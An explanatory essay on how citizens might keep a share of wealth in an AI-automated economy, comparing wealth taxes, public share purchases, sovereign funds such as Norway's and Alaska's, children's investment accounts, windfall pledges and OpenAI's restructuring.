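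Even if AI systems respected human property forever, people could lose most of their share of the world's wealth. Suppose all capital earns 30 percent a year, and AI systems own 1 percent of it and reinvest everything they earn. People own the other 99 percent and spend a fifth of their income, so their wealth grows by 24 percent a year. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 97 years. People would be vastly richer by then, so this needn't make anyone poor. But human owners would be in the same position as voters in the pessimists' version of the argument, living well only as long as somebody more powerful chose to respect their rights.

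## Could shared ownership secure the gains before power shifts?

While the economy still needs capital owners, taxing them heavily reduces investment and drives some owners abroad. Once AI makes them dispensable, heavy taxes may do less economic harm, but by then the majority may have lost the power to impose them.

If AI replaces investors and founders before it replaces soldiers and police, voters may have some years in between to act, but they might not notice when those years begin.

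In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thought that powerful politicians were already fighting for a wealth tax and losing, and that people worried about this could add little to their campaign. One alternative he gave was to keep the government democratic and trust it to tax the owners later. The other approach is for the public to acquire part of the capital now, so that it doesn't have to win a fight over taxes when it is weakest.

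### What would it cost to buy in early?

A government could buy shares with borrowed money. Owners who sell at the market price have no reason to invest less. Suppose the government borrows $1 trillion at 4 percent. If AI makes the shares return 30 percent a year, they are worth about $13.8 trillion after ten years, and the debt is $1.5 trillion. If AI falls short of expectations and the shares lose half their value over the same period, taxpayers lose about $1 trillion, but they still have wages to pay it with.

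Shared ownership works like insurance, because the shares pay most if people lose their jobs. But if other investors also expect a boom, they will demand a higher price for their shares, and the government will probably have to pay more interest.

A government could also take shares as a tax. If it took 2 percent of private shares each year and reinvested as much of the income as private owners do, it would own 18 percent of the total after ten years and half after about 34. But this is a wealth tax, and it has all the drawbacks of one while owners are still needed.

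Public ownership still depends on somebody enforcing it. But keeping shares the public already owns is easier than passing a new tax, because opponents only have to block the tax, while anyone who wants the shares has to change the law or break it. Early sharing might also make democracy safer. If Boix is right that the rich accept elections more readily when incomes are fairly equal, they would have less to fear from a public that already owned much of the capital.

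### How much control should citizens have?

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. The first two columns below follow their scale, from least control to most.

| Scheme | What citizens control | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The donors |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that can tax and regulate firms | A legislature that cuts the payment |
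| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also owns shares | A legislature or ruler who spends the fund or keeps its income |
| Universal basic capital | Income-earning assets in their own names | Citizens who sell, or a government that seizes the assets |
| Capital with shut-off switches | Equipment that they can stop | Anyone who can disable the switches |

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on philanthropy, although Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Donors choose who receives their money, and they can change their minds.

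Shares have an advantage over a basic income funded by taxes on domestic firms, because a company can move abroad to avoid a tax, but its shareholders remain entitled to any dividends it pays. This matters most for countries with few AI companies. Kenya can't tax a shareholder in California, for example, but a Kenyan public fund could buy shares in the same company and receive dividends from it.

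Shares don't always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has about 61 percent of the votes, so the public couldn't outvote him even if it owned every other share. Trammell and Ho accept that a public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of separate small shareholdings.

#### Why not just give people cash?

Anyone with a basic income could use it to buy shares, so a government needs a reason to give people shares instead. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons.

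People might save too little or invest badly, since they are used to being able to earn a living. Russia's experience supports this worry. In 1992 the government gave nearly 150 million people vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs quickly for very little, and a few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Patel point out that such a mistake would be permanent in an automated economy, because neither the person who spent the money nor her heirs could earn it back. They suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. The objection is that this treats adults like children, when some have a good reason to sell quickly, such as needing an expensive operation.

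A second reason is that concentrated ownership can harm people who had no part in the sale. Someone with enough autonomous drones could threaten a whole society, so each person who keeps some capital helps protect her neighbours. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument for widespread gun ownership. The argument is weak for ordinary index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes, but stronger for voting shares or the shut-off switches.

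Their last reason is economies of scale. A large public fund can invest in private firms that small investors can't reach, and it can vote on behalf of everyone. But whoever controls such a fund becomes very powerful. Trammell and Patel suggest milder remedies, such as letting banks invest deposits more freely and using taxes or regulation to push fast-growing firms to go public.

Handing out capital once wouldn't be enough, because economies of scale would also make equal shares unequal again. If large investors earn 26 percent a year and small accounts earn 24 percent, and everyone reinvests everything, after 20 years the small accounts will have shrunk by more than a quarter relative to the large ones.

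### Norway's fund

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns part of many oil fields, and puts the money in a sovereign wealth fund that invests only abroad. According to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, after a small loss in the third quarter. That is nearly 4 million kroner, or roughly $400,000, for each Norwegian. Shares made up 72.1 percent of the fund at the end of June, according to *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund.

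Norwegians can't sell their part of the fund or take it with them if they emigrate. They get public services instead. The government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027 (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026), and a budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (the same magazine's *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). The total is about 2.8 percent of the fund's value. A guideline sets spending at about 3 percent over time, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, so the money should last indefinitely.

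The guideline isn't a law, and a simple majority in parliament could abandon it, but Norway's parties have kept fairly close to it since 2001. This is the best evidence that voters can own great wealth together without spending it all before the next election, though nobody has tried to take the fund from them by force.

A public fund can also tempt a ruler to steal from it. Najib Razak, then Malaysia's prime minister, oversaw a state fund called 1MDB, from which the US Justice Department believes officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion. Voters removed Najib in 2018 and a court later sent him to prison, but if elections and courts had both failed, he could have used the fund as his own money.

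Shares held abroad depend on foreign governments as well. In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A small country that bought into American AI companies would be trusting the US government to let those companies keep paying it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal cash dividend from its oil fund every year since 1982. A formula in state law set the amount for more than three decades. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend. Residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,000, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*.

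A senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the state constitution allowed the fund's income to go to dividends without a yearly vote. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut in 2017, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The legislature now has to approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

Alaska's legislators have paid much smaller dividends than the formula requires. In 2025 the formula implied about $3,900 (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska Senate committee drops proposed 2025 PFD to $1,000 per recipient*, 2025), but they paid $1,000. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

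A family of four therefore got $11,600 less in 2025 than it would have under the formula. Rich and poor families of the same size lost the same amount, whereas an income tax, which Alaska doesn't have, would have taken more from the rich.

KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026) reports that Alaska legislators on both sides thought the state could no longer afford the dividend formula. The dividend had to compete with public services for the same money. A popular payment can shrink in this way even where people vote and the courts are independent.

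The fund has lasted better than the dividend and is worth $89 billion. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to spend the principal, and changing that would take a statewide vote. The accumulated earnings are less protected, because a majority of the legislature can spend them with the governor's consent.

In 2026, Alaskan politicians proposed opposite solutions for the state's dividend. In January, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked the legislature to put a new dividend formula in the constitution. The Alaska Governor's Office's *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (2026) estimated that the formula would pay $3,600 a year. In June, Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend permanently and paying each eligible resident $10,000 once.

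The ordinary dividend, at $1,200 a year, would pay each resident more than $10,000 within nine years. Some might still accept the offer because they needed the money immediately, and they would be giving up the dividends of Alaskans not yet born. People who had just lost their jobs to AI might accept a similar offer for their share of a national fund.

### Accounts for American children

The 2025 American tax law created Trump Accounts, a small version of universal basic capital. The government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, according to the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts*. The accounts hold American index funds, and children generally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18. 401(k) Specialist's *4 Million Children Signed Up for Trump Accounts* quotes the slogan "Every American a shareholder".

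By mid-June 2026, parents had signed up only about 6 million of the country's 73 million children, and some experts feared that poorer families would miss out (InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*, 2026). The Treasury then opened accounts for everyone eligible, which brought the number to roughly 70 million by October (Cirrone's *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, 2026). But parents still have to claim an account before the $1,000 arrives (*Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026), so some of the poorest children may never receive it.

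By late November, Trump Accounts had taken in more than $9 billion, including over $1 billion from families (Ramesh 2026, *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions*). That averages about $130 per child, far too little to live on.

In the official illustration, $1,000 grows to $6,000 in 18 years, or about 10.5 percent a year. If AI raised the return to 24 percent, the child would have $48,000. But a billionaire's shares in the same fund would grow just as fast, so the child would not own a larger part of the economy than before. The government would have to deposit much more to change that.

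It would also have to keep making deposits, because a single distribution would leave out everyone born later. Alexander notes that people who had been investing for centuries would be enormously richer than the young, even if they had started with very little. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a "baby bonus" for each new child.

Governments can easily stop new deposits. The American deposits will end with children born in 2028 unless Congress extends them, and automatic enrolment depends on temporary Treasury regulations (CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids*). Britain began a similar scheme in 2005, usually giving £250 to each newborn. A new government ended it for children born after the start of 2011 to save money, but let the older children keep their accounts.

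Elected governments sometimes take accounts that people already have. In 2008 Argentina's government, with the approval of Congress, nationalised private pension accounts worth roughly $25 billion. Two years later Hungary's government put heavy pressure on nearly 3 million savers to hand theirs to the state.

Personal accounts still have one advantage over a public fund. If elections ended but courts kept enforcing property law, people would still receive dividends on shares in their own names, while a ruler could keep all the income of a public fund. If the courts failed too, neither would protect anybody. Only the shut-off switches could then give people some power, which is the best argument for taking such an odd idea seriously. Trammell and Ho warn that fewer options may be politically feasible even as technology makes new ones possible.

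### Promises by AI companies

AI companies could promise to share their profits before anyone knows which of them will succeed. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding contract in which a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, for example more than 1 percent of world output. One percent is about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has earned in a year. A company that had promised 20 percent of anything above this level and then made $2 trillion would owe $160 billion.

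The clause should hardly discourage investment today, because it costs a company nothing unless the company becomes extremely profitable. Enforcing it once those profits arrive would be harder. A company that owed $160 billion a year could move its business to a new firm that had never signed, or fight in court for a decade. If the government depended on the company's AI for defence, officials might not want to enforce the contract. No leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause.

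OpenAI made a similar promise and then dropped it. Its 2019 structure capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with the rest going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, although OpenAI never made clear exactly what the nonprofit would do with the money.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped investments with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, the power to appoint its directors, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions and didn't oppose the change.

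The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does fairly well, but the public lost most in the case where OpenAI does extremely well, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. Suppose an early investor put in $1 million and her stake grew to $50 million. Under the cap, she would have kept all of it. If the stake grew to $10 billion, she would have kept $100 million and the nonprofit would have received the other 99 percent. The Foundation now owns about a quarter of OpenAI in either case, ignoring its right to extra shares and any dilution when the company issues new ones.

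OpenAI ended the cap because it needed money from investors who wanted unlimited returns. One investor quoted by Alexander said so openly. The public had no enforceable contract and had to rely on two state officials to bargain for it. So a company may cancel such a promise while it still needs investors, or ignore it once it no longer needs anybody.

### Public stakes and open investment

Governments could get shares in AI companies in exchange for things the companies want. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel was already due to receive. A government could ask for similar terms when an AI company needs public land, a bailout or help building power stations. If companies know the terms in advance and can refuse, such deals should discourage investment less than a capital levy would. OpenAI itself proposed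 a public wealth fund in its April 2026 programme.

A stake like the one in Intel brings money but little control, since the government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gives officials a financial reason to regulate the company leniently. A later administration could sell the shares, and a president who ignored elections could use the income to pay for the police.

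The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies more on private investors. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he imagines private companies developing the most advanced AI under the law of their host country and selling shares to people and governments worldwide. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory like CERN. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would share in its success, so they would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

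This could begin early, because stock markets and company law already exist. But buying shares at a fair price doesn't redistribute wealth. Someone with $1,000 gets $1,000 worth of AI shares, and the quarter of Americans with no net wealth get nothing unless somebody buys shares for them. If a government did so, that would amount to a sovereign wealth fund or universal basic capital.

The host government could also end the arrangement by nationalising the company or cancelling foreigners' shares. Foreign shareholders couldn't vote against this, and they would have to appeal to the host country's courts. Their governments could threaten to retaliate, for example by seizing the host country's investments abroad. The threat would give shareholders some protection even if the courts failed, but a country with far more powerful AI than its rivals might not fear it.
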